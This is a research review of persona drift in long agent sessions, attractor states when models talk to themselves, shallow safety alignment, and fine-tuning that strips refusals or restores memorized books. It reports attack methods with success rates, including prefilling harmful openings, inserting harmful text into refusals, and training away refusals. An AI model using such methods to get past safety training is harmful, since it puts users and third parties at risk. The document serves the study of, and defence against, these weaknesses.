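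Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 means fully in the assistant's usual manner. To separate the effect of the session from that of length, the researchers also asked the questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is

Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. It was 0.65 for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3, but about zero for Llama 3.3 70B. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted which models would drift. The table gives the scores of four Claude models, along with their scores when a short reminder followed the real session.

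| Model | After filler | After the real session | After the session and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

Ding and colleagues regard Opus 4.1 as an unexplained exception to the drift in the other Claude models, but its score after filler was already so low that it had little room to fall. Answer length, which can be measured without a judge, suggests that the session did affect it. When the researchers asked for a single command and nothing else, Opus 4.1's typical answer was 7 to 10 times as long after a real session as after filler.

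Session length does not seem to cause the drift. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same figure by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the answers about as much as the real one. The most likely explanation is in-context learning. A real session contains many messages in which an agent writes in a personal, first-person style, and the model continues in that style, even though nobody planted the pattern. The session came from Claude, so models from other companies were continuing a style that was not their own.

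The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Sonnet 5 an average gap of only 0.17, and the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed more on which models drift more. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models do not all drift less.

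Long sessions often go through compaction, in which software replaces the older part of the context with a summary. Compaction did not meaningfully restore the assistant persona, even though it can remove the text that caused the drift. The average gap changed by only −0.03 over 169 compactions.

The reminder worked much better. It consisted of two short exchanges: one stated that the model was an AI assistant without preferences, and the other demonstrated a one-line answer. It raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91, while unrelated exchanges of the same form raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. But the reminder nearly supplies the answers to questions about preferences. It also raised Opus 4.1's score to 2.77, far above its score of 0.88 after filler. The reminder therefore seems to impose a cautious manner rather than restore the model's earlier one.

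Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. Its internal state moved back toward the assistant, but its scores fell slightly instead of recovering. The two studies may disagree about coding because the axis separates the assistant from characters such as ghosts and bards, while the score detects a more personal tone. Questions such as "Who are you?" produced an average gap of just 0.09 in the six models for which Ding and colleagues broke down the results. The models still identified themselves as AI systems, although their manner had changed.

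### Assigned characters fade into the assistant

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that a model told to play a villain becomes more like the assistant over time, which should not happen if long contexts simply wore away post-training. The researchers assigned eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, to seven post-trained models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families. Each dialogue ran for more than 100 rounds and contained either interview questions about the character or ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip. The researchers cut the dialogues off at ten points and added test questions to each version.

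The characters faded in both the interview dialogues and those where the user asked for help with tasks, and they faded faster in the latter. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire shifted from the character's traits toward those of the same model with no assigned character. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished models with a character from those without one. At the start, models in character answered more harmful questions than the default assistant, but their refusal rate rose toward the assistant's as the dialogue went on. In the interview dialogues, they also refused more harmless questions. Larger models stayed in character better, but none did so fully.

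A character assigned in the prompt depends on an instruction that makes up a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that such instructions can lose force within eight rounds, and names declining attention to them as a possible cause. A long run of one repeated word overwhelms the prompt before it in a similar way. The default assistant is stored in the weights and needs no such instruction, so the model returns to it as the assigned character weakens.

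Luz de Araujo and colleagues describe the change as a return to baseline behavior and suggest that the model's "strong pretrained priors" prevail. Their baseline, however, is the post-trained model without a character, not the base model. Phrases such as "As an AI" became more common as the characters faded, and in Maczan's comparison post-trained models produced such disclaimers far more often than base models did. The prior therefore seems to come largely from post-training. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, ordinary tasks pulled models toward the assistant, as they did when Qwen stopped playing the dealer in inside information.

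### Models talking to themselves

A different kind of drift appears when two copies of a model talk to each other with no task. Anthropic described it in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 report on the model's testing. In at least 90% of such conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness, then thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit, emoji or messages that represented silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it did not deliberately train the model to behave this way.

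The late messages are as repetitive as some output from repeated-word prompts, but they arise differently. When the copies could end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, before any spiritual exchange. The state may depend partly on having to continue when nothing is left to discuss. That can't fully explain it, because Opus 4 also entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which it had a task or role. In one test, it had been planning a criminal network for a tester and ended with lines in the style of Buddhist scripture.

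Later Claude models end conversations with themselves differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, from notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common endings for several models. Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state in 32% of conversations, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in exchanges of emoji in roughly 60%. Mythos Preview ended 55% of its conversations in a coherent but circular discussion of why it could not stop. According to *Overview*, from the same notes, a user who repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only "hi" received a serialized story with recurring characters, whereas a plain continuation of the input would be another "hi".

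Other companies' models can reach the bliss state too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash settled into it within the first half of the conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not.

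The endpoints are more distinct when conversations have a set topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics and converted each message into a vector that represents its meaning and style. Debates by different models began in a shared region of the vector space, then moved to a separate region for each model. The same happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. The study did not include base models, so it does not show whether these regions come from pretraining or post-training.

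Lopez-Sola and colleagues' results are mixed on whether the conversations return models to base model behavior. After the conversations, every model with room to improve gave more safe answers to harmful questions about science. This suggests a move away from base model behavior, because in the one pair the researchers compared, Llama 3.1 70B, the base model gave fewer safe answers than its post-trained version. Answers to a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive suggest a move toward base model behavior. The base Llama model answered much as people do, the post-trained version was gloomier on three of the four scales, and the conversations made the other models' answers less gloomy.

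A general loss of post-training should have moved both results toward the base model, but the safety result moved away from it. The spiritual content may not have caused the safer answers, since a conversation about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers in DeepSeek V4 Flash. Either way, a model can sound quite unlike the assistant without giving more harmful answers.

### Base model text or another character

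Most of this evidence suggests that drift leads to another character or tone. The drifted models still take turns, respond to what the other party wrote and usually identify themselves as AI systems. The axis they move along also exists in base models, so moving along it doesn't bring a model closer to its base. In terms of Anthropic's persona selection model, the conversation has supplied new evidence about who is speaking. The emoji loops are the hardest to explain this way, because a base model given the same transcript would probably continue the loop too.

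None of these studies compared a drifted model with its own base model on the same conversation, which is the test that reversion requires. ContextEcho's method could be adapted for it. Researchers would stop a drifted conversation c, add an unrelated question, and compute the KL divergence between the post-trained model P and the base model B over the tokens of the answer:

D(c) = average of KL(P ‖ B) after c and the question.

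They would then repeat the measurement after a conversation c′ of the same length in which the model had remained the assistant. If the model reverts toward its base, D(c) should be clearly smaller than D(c′). If the answers differ between the two conversations but D(c) is no smaller, the model has changed its character without approaching its base. The second conversation is needed because both models imitate the transcript they receive, as they do with many-shot prompts. Gemma 2 27B would be a good first model to test, since both versions are public and Lu and colleagues have already mapped its characters.

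## Where in a response post-training changes the output

The proposed test for drift averages the KL divergence over a whole answer, so it doesn't show where in the answer the base and post-trained models differ. Research from 2024 found that on harmful requests they differ mainly in the first few tokens, where a post-trained model normally begins to refuse. This pattern is known as shallow alignment. It suggests that many degenerate inputs work by getting a model past its usual opening, after which it continues the text much as its base model would.

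### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their post-trained versions. They used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and took a harmful answer to each from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then ran both models of each pair over these fixed answers. For a request x and an answer y, the divergence at position k is

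KLₖ = Σ P(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) · ln( P(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / B(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ),

with P for the post-trained model and B for the base model, as before. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Among the post-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test how much these openings alone reduce harmful output, Qi and colleagues began a base model's answer with one of them and let the model continue. GPT-4 judged whether the result was harmful.

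| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the response with a few words of refusal made the base models about as safe as the post-trained ones, which gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without any supplied opening. Pretraining data contain many refusals, and a base model continues a refusal as it would any other text, so post-training only has to make a model start refusing.

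An extreme case shows why this is a weakness. Suppose post-training made the first token of a harmful answer impossible but changed nothing after it. The whole answer would have zero probability, and the model would pass an ordinary safety test. But if someone supplied the first token, the model would continue as its base model does.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can supply the start of its answer, a technique called prefilling. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

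### Training on recoveries

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to cases missing from training. People who write demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards the model based on its own answers, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, training can almost never penalize what would follow a different opening.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. The fine-tuning data included 256 harmful requests, and half the time up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal. It also included ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, to limit changes to its other behavior. After fine-tuning, the model diverged much more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. When the first 5 tokens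 of a harmful answer were supplied, the rate of harmful output fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens supplied, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%.

The training also helped against attacks that don't write the response's opening directly. On one set of requests, it cut the success rate of adversarial text found by an automated search from 65.6% to 19.0%. General quality fell slightly, as the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%.

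Models refuse less often as the harmful text supplied at the start of their answer gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) began Gemma-2-9B's answers with 500 tokens of harmful text. On one standard set of requests, the ordinary chat model then refused 0.4% of the time, and a version trained on examples of recovery refused 58.1%. Claude Sonnet 4, which they regard as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Recovery training seems to move the point of failure further into the answer without removing it.

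### Why training changes later tokens so little

Developers train on whole refusals, so it is not obvious why the effect should be concentrated at the start. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive it from the gradients that drive training. Autoregressive consistency is their term for a model's tendency to keep extending whatever kind of text it has begun. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of answers if for every small ε there is a position t_c after which

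p(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ) > 1 − ε.

In words, the model becomes almost certain of each next token once the answer is under way.

Fine-tuning on refusals mainly teaches the model to begin them, because the base model already continues a refusal correctly once it has begun. The loss on a token to which the model gives probability p is −ln p. The model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the correct token's logit has size 1 − p. For example, if the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a later word a probability of 0.99, the gradient has size 0.98 at the first word and only 0.01 at the later one.

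Lyu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, predictions at late positions stay close to the base model's, both in fine-tuning and in one common method of training on preferred and rejected answers. The proof covers a fixed number of training steps, and the size of each step must shrink as that number grows. It therefore describes short training with small updates better than the long post-training of a current model.

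Their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. They ran Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B over 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off around 0.5, not near 1. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is already high when several wordings would work equally well.

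That reply doesn't work for the theorem, which depends on exact token probabilities. The proof takes the matrix that relates changes in the logits to changes in the probabilities and limits the sum of its squared entries to 2ε. At ε = 0.5 the limit is 1, but this sum cannot exceed 1/4 for any probability distribution, so the limit rules nothing out. An average of 0.5 may still combine many near-certain tokens with some uncertain ones, and the argument would hold for the near-certain tokens. The mechanism is therefore plausible as a tendency, although the theorem does not strictly cover the models in the experiment.

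Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, attributes shallow alignment to the training objective. Young proves that the gradient concentrates on positions where the harmfulness of an answer is still being decided and vanishes after that. For example, if an answer is equally likely to be harmful or harmless before its first word, and certain to be harmless after "I cannot", no later word can make the answer less likely to be harmful. The preference data may add to the imbalance, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes a preferred answer from a rejected one often lies in the early tokens.

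### Incomplete learning and base-favored tokens

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also start from weak gradients at late positions. Lyu and colleagues take these to mean that little remains to be learned late in a refusal, but Bach and colleagues think a good deal remains and the training signal is too weak for the model to learn it. They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only its own term.

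Bach and colleagues looked for places where learning was incomplete by counting base-favored tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the post-trained model does after the same text. After harmful requests with an adversarial opening, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 after the fifteenth. For ordinary requests, the counts were 30 and 25. Most of the tokens were line breaks, brackets, other punctuation and the end-of-text marker, not harmful words.

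The number of base-favored tokens is a poor sign of missing training. Probabilities add up to 1, so when post-training makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely, and those are base-favored by definition. Even a perfectly trained model would have them. The counts were also highest at the start of the answer, where post-training had changed the output most. Some of the difference may also come from the change of release, because the comparison paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model.

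Bach and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on tokens that the base model favors in harmful answers. The same training also had the models imitate a teacher that exaggerates the difference between the post-trained model and its base. The table gives the success rate of prefilled harmful openings.

| Model | Before the extra training | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
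| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The method clearly helps, but probably not for the stated reason. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), reports that base-favored tokens became more frequent after the extra training, and presents this as confirmation that the penalty works. If these tokens marked incomplete learning, completing the learning should have made them rarer. The increase makes more sense if the method pushes the model's predictions further from the base model's.

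Bach and colleagues changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's output without any training. As the model generated its answer, they lowered the logit of each base-favored token in proportion to the base model's preference for it. This reduced the success rate of a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. Divergence from the base model fell from 10 at the start of the answer to 6 by the twentieth token, compared with about 1.8 to 0.5 without the adjustment. Because the adjustment only exaggerates differences that post-training had already made, its success suggests that even the small difference at later positions favors refusal.

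### Past the opening, or onto a different text

Shallow alignment helps explain why several degenerate inputs work. The stray space that Lin and colleagues added to the chat format changes which first tokens are likely, and alignment is most vulnerable at that position. A context full of harmful exchanges also makes a compliant opening more likely. A model that has been repeating a word diverges hundreds of tokens into its answer, far beyond the positions where Qi and colleagues found large differences. But they measured harmful answers in the chat format, so extending their result to diverged text is a guess.

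A model seems to continue whatever kind of text it has just been given, wherever in the answer that text appears, so distance from the opening doesn't fully predict its behavior. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short stretch of harmful text at a random point in an otherwise normal refusal, often many tokens after it began. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B then produced harmful output more than 75% of the time.

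Lyu and colleagues further trained three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat to test whether recovery training transfers between positions. The table gives the rate of harmful output when the supplied harmful text was 25 or 100 tokens long.

| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
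| Recoveries from a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recoveries from harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on more refusals of the usual kind left the model highly vulnerable. Training on recoveries from a harmful opening helped much less when the harmful text came later in the response. Training on recoveries from harmful text in the middle of a refusal protected the start almost as well as training aimed at the start. Longer stretches of harmful text remained more effective in every case, so even the best of these methods only partly removed the model's tendency to continue what it has begun.

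### Models that assess the request first

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so safety training can shape those steps as well as the answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward such models for assessing in their reasoning whether a request was harmful and for answering consistently with that assessment. Other rewards discouraged harmful content and encouraged useful alternatives. The training raised the rate of safe responses to adversarial prompts from 53.2% to 98.4% in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

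Sun and colleagues averaged the divergence at each position over all responses long enough to reach that position. The divergence stayed high throughout responses to harmful requests and stayed low on general tasks, so safety training can change much more than a response's opening phrase. They compared the finished model with the same reasoning model before safety training, not with a pretrained base model, so the result does not show how far the finished model is from its base. Part of the lasting difference may come from the fixed pattern of assessment and refusal that the model learned to write.

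In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately use shallow alignment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They compared each model before and after this training, using the same instructions. The divergence between the two versions spanned the positions where the assessment usually appears, peaked around the usual position of the decision, and then faded.

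This measurement is weaker than it looks, because Ma and colleagues scored an ordinary reply from the original chat model. That reply contained no assessment or decision, so the peak is only where a decision would normally appear.

Ma and colleagues got better evidence by writing the decision line themselves. When they wrote "refuse", even the models without the extra training gave a safe reply in all 104 test conversations. This matches the earlier result with base models and refusal openings, but with an explicit label in place of the opening. When they wrote "comply", the models without the extra training became much less safe, while the safety of the trained models fell far less. The training had therefore changed the reply as well as the choice of label.

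How far this protection extends into the reply depends on the model. Ma and colleagues set the decision to "refuse" and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply. All the models became less safe as the supplied text grew longer. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model declined only gradually, but the trained Qwen model was soon little safer than its untrained version.

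Deliberation can also appear without a prescribed format. After the extra training by Bach and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B answered 196 of 384 prefilled requests safely and with explicit discussion of safety, up from 9. The prefilled text was still harmful, but the model often reconsidered it before continuing.

### When a small divergence is only agreement

A small divergence late in a response is easy to misread. If the answers come from the post-trained model itself, the average divergences at the individual positions add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers:

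KL(P ‖ B over whole answers) = Σₖ E[KLₖ].

Suppose that post-training's only effect was to raise the probability that an answer to a harmful request opens with "I cannot" from 2% to 98%. This would almost completely change how the model responds to such requests. If we count the opening as a single token, the divergence between the post-trained and base models there is 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.02) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.98), or about 3.7. At every later position it is zero, because both models continue each opening in the same way. A small divergence late in a refusal may therefore mean only that both models continue a refusal in similar ways, as the base models with supplied openings evidently did.

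Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the divergence on harmful answers, where a thoroughly trained model, unlike a base model, should break off. A small divergence there is better evidence of shallow alignment, but the two models can still differ in an important way. If the post-trained model had a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse at each token of a harmful answer, and the base model a 0.01% chance, the divergence would be only about 0.036 per token, which would be hard to see on a graph that starts at 1.8. Over 200 tokens, however, the post-trained model would have an 87% chance of breaking off, and the base model a 2% chance.

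The height of the curve can also mislead readers about the total divergence. In the measurements by Bach and colleagues, five positions at 1.8 would add up to 9, while the next 195 positions would add 97.5 if the divergence stayed at 0.5. Their graph covers only about 20 positions, so it doesn't show whether the difference persists that long.

A large total divergence would not necessarily reflect differences in safety. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which a model in safety training differed most from its teacher. Safety-relevant tokens made up 29.0% of these and accounted for 48.3% of the divergence. The rest were mainly function words and stylistic choices.

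Some words occur mostly at certain positions, so a word's average divergence also reflects where it occurs. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by computing the average divergence at the positions where a word occurs and subtracting it from the word's own average. If "cannot" had an average divergence of 2.0 and its usual positions had an average of 1.5, only 0.5 would be specific to the word. The same correction could show whether the start of a refusal is special because of its position or only because of the words that occur there.

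A model's behavior after a harmful opening is more direct evidence than the divergence. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 56.1% of the time after 20 supplied tokens and 57.0% after 40, so the rate had nearly leveled off. Its base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time with no harmful opening. If the chat model had fully reverted, its rate should have been at least as high. The remaining resistance is modest, though, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied much more often in the prefilling test by Bach and colleagues.

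Zhang and colleagues found that a model can still refuse even deep into a harmful answer. At regular intervals, they inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn, let the model write up to 20 more tokens, and stopped the answer if those tokens contained a refusal. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The method worked best on models that already refused direct requests reliably.

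A simple classifier could also distinguish harmful from harmless answers using the model's internal state at the inserted marker. It was more than 99.5% accurate in several model families, and much more accurate than a classifier that used the last token of the answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test pretrained base models, which may also represent the difference between harmful and harmless text. The refusals are harder to attribute to pretraining, because pretraining data seldom includes these markers. Refusal training still seems to affect the model deep into an answer, but the effect depends heavily on a cue that a new turn is beginning.

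## Undoing post-training with a little more training

Fine-tuning is another way to test whether post-training is only a thin layer over the base model. Unlike the inputs described so far, it changes the model's weights. If the layer is thin, a little more training should be able to remove it and leave the base model. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that further training can remove a model's refusals, but it is harder to show that the base model comes back.

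### Removing refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and others found that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could break a chat model's safety training, and that harmless data could weaken it too. Later models have the same weakness. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two of them on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so most harmful requests still failed. A very small set can do more damage if the model overfits it. Xie, Song and Luo undid safety training with ten harmless examples in 2025, according to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026).

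Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how far an attacker could take this kind of training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an added stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach the level of dangerous capability it classes as "High".

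After this training, the model still reasoned step by step before answering, used a web browser and carried out the user's request, so it behaved very differently from a base model. Fine-tuning can evidently remove refusals without removing these other behaviors. However, Wallace and colleagues chose a method that largely preserves reasoning, and cruder fine-tuning might preserve less.

### Base models also refuse

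A chat model trained further until it never refuses may be further from its base model than it was before. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat models built on them. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

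We can calculate what this implies for a model that has lost its refusals through further training. Suppose each model has its own probability of refusing, which is the same for every harmful request, and we compare models only on whether they refuse. The table gives the KL divergence from two possible base models.

| Model | Refusal rate | Divergence from a base model that refuses 48% | Divergence from a base model that refuses 13% |
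|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 90% | 0.40 | 1.53 |
| Stripped model | 0% | 0.65 | 0.14 |

A model stripped of all refusals is further from the base model's refusal rate than the chat model is if the base model refuses 48% of harmful requests, but much closer if the base model refuses 13%. The stripped and chat models are equally far from the base model when it refuses about 41%.

Real base models fall on both sides of that line. The 13% comes from a test of Pythia 12B that a commenter posted below the article. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, the same model refused every harmful request, often by claiming not to understand or not to be able to help, so a base model's refusal rate can depend on the prompt. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, base models with no supplied opening gave harmful answers more than two thirds of the time, so they refused less than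 a third of the time.

Some base models may refuse harmful requests because they were trained on chatbot output. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, when its answers had already spread across the web, and their developers may also have filtered the data or added synthetic text. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety tests because they believed its developers had already built safety alignment into it. But chatbot output can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 7B was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT appeared and still refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in a short, blunt sentence.

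Kissane and colleagues also found that, in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, a direction in the chat model's internal states that separates harmful from harmless requests also affects refusals in the base model. Removing this direction nearly eliminated the base models' refusals, while adding it made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these base models already had. If so, an attack that disables the mechanism altogether would remove something that came from pretraining. Removing the direction did not stop refusals in the LLaMA 1 7B base model, so the finding may not extend to older models.

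### Turning gpt-oss-20b back into a text predictor

Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to recover the base model. In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Morris published gpt-oss-20b-base, a version of the smaller model that continues text instead of answering. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Morris had first tried to get this behavior with clever prompts, which did not work. Morris then reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a very small change to them might be enough to restore the base model's behavior.

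The change was a low-rank update, which alters a large table of weights by adding the product of two narrow ones. A 1,000-by-1,000 table has a million weights, but a 1,000-by-10 table and a 10-by-1,000 table together have only 20,000 numbers to adjust. Morris trained an update with about 60 million adjustable numbers, equal to 0.3% of the model's 20.9 billion parameters, on ordinary web pages. Afterwards the model no longer reasoned step by step by default, and it wrote things that OpenAI's version would refuse to write. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried.

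OpenAI has never released the base model behind gpt-oss, so nobody outside the company can measure how close the new model comes to it. Morris claims to have recovered only "the base model's *distribution* with some error", not the original weights. A model that has just trained on web pages will write like a web page whether or not the training has undone its post-training. On material missing from the new training data, such as program code or poetry, its predictions should match the base model's more closely if the update undid post-training than if it only taught the model to imitate web pages.

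The book passages are better evidence that something from earlier training came back, since a small sample of web pages is unlikely to have contained them. But there are only six excerpts, and VentureBeat doesn't report how many of them the original gpt-oss-20b would recite from the same openings, so we can't tell how much of the recitation is due to the update.

The model also kept some assistant behavior. When Morris labeled the turns of a dialogue "Human" and "Assistant", it sometimes answered like a polite chatbot. A true base model trained on data up to June 2024, the cutoff OpenAI gives for gpt-oss, might do the same, because its training data would include many such dialogues. The model's performance on reasoning tasks in OpenAI's own chat format is stronger evidence, because it could still do them, though less well than before. OpenAI taught the model to reason in this format during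 post-training, so the update seems to have suppressed the effects of post-training on plain text without erasing them.

The small size of the update fits the idea that post-training is a thin layer but does not establish it. Developers also use low-rank updates to teach models new tasks, and the 0.3% figure measures how much Morris changed, not how much OpenAI's post-training had changed. A stronger test would apply the same procedure to a chat model whose base is public and compute the KL divergence between the resulting model and that base. Morris told VentureBeat that the next step would be to try the method on models such as Qwen's.

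### Recovering memorized books

Further training can also bring back memorized text. Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT both by making it repeat a word and by fine-tuning it to complete raw text again. Cooper (2026), who worked on that study, recalls in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the fine-tuned model produced pieces of *New York Times* articles.

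Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026) that a model can recite books while it remains an assistant. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand a plot summary into a full passage in a given author's style. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and sampled 100 answers per passage. Even a model fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by other authors, and the longest word-for-word runs exceeded 460 words. Before fine-tuning, no run from GPT-4o was longer than 26 words.

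The effect depended on the fine-tuning data. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the pretraining data, worked about as well as Murakami's, while machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on text resembling the pretraining data restores the model's access to what it has stored.

Their main result was that a fine-tuned model could reproduce as much as 85% to 90% of a book. They measured this by coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within some run of at least five words that also appears in the model's output. In a September 2026 reply, Cooper argues that this measure is invalid. Five-word runs can match by chance, and researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as in the repetition experiment. The summaries also supply names, events and their order, so a capable model might produce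 a short phrase from the book without having memorized it. Cooper would test for this by running the whole procedure on books published after the model was trained.

One version of the paper by Liu and colleagues answers part of this criticism. It estimates chance matches by comparing passages written for one book with the text of an unrelated book. Average coverage was 11%, well below the 49% average for books by authors outside the fine-tuning data. It was still above the 7% that GPT-4o scored on the right books before fine-tuning, so some of the rise probably comes from the models learning to write more like novelists. The comparison does not address the hints in the summaries, because the summaries described a different book from the one being checked.

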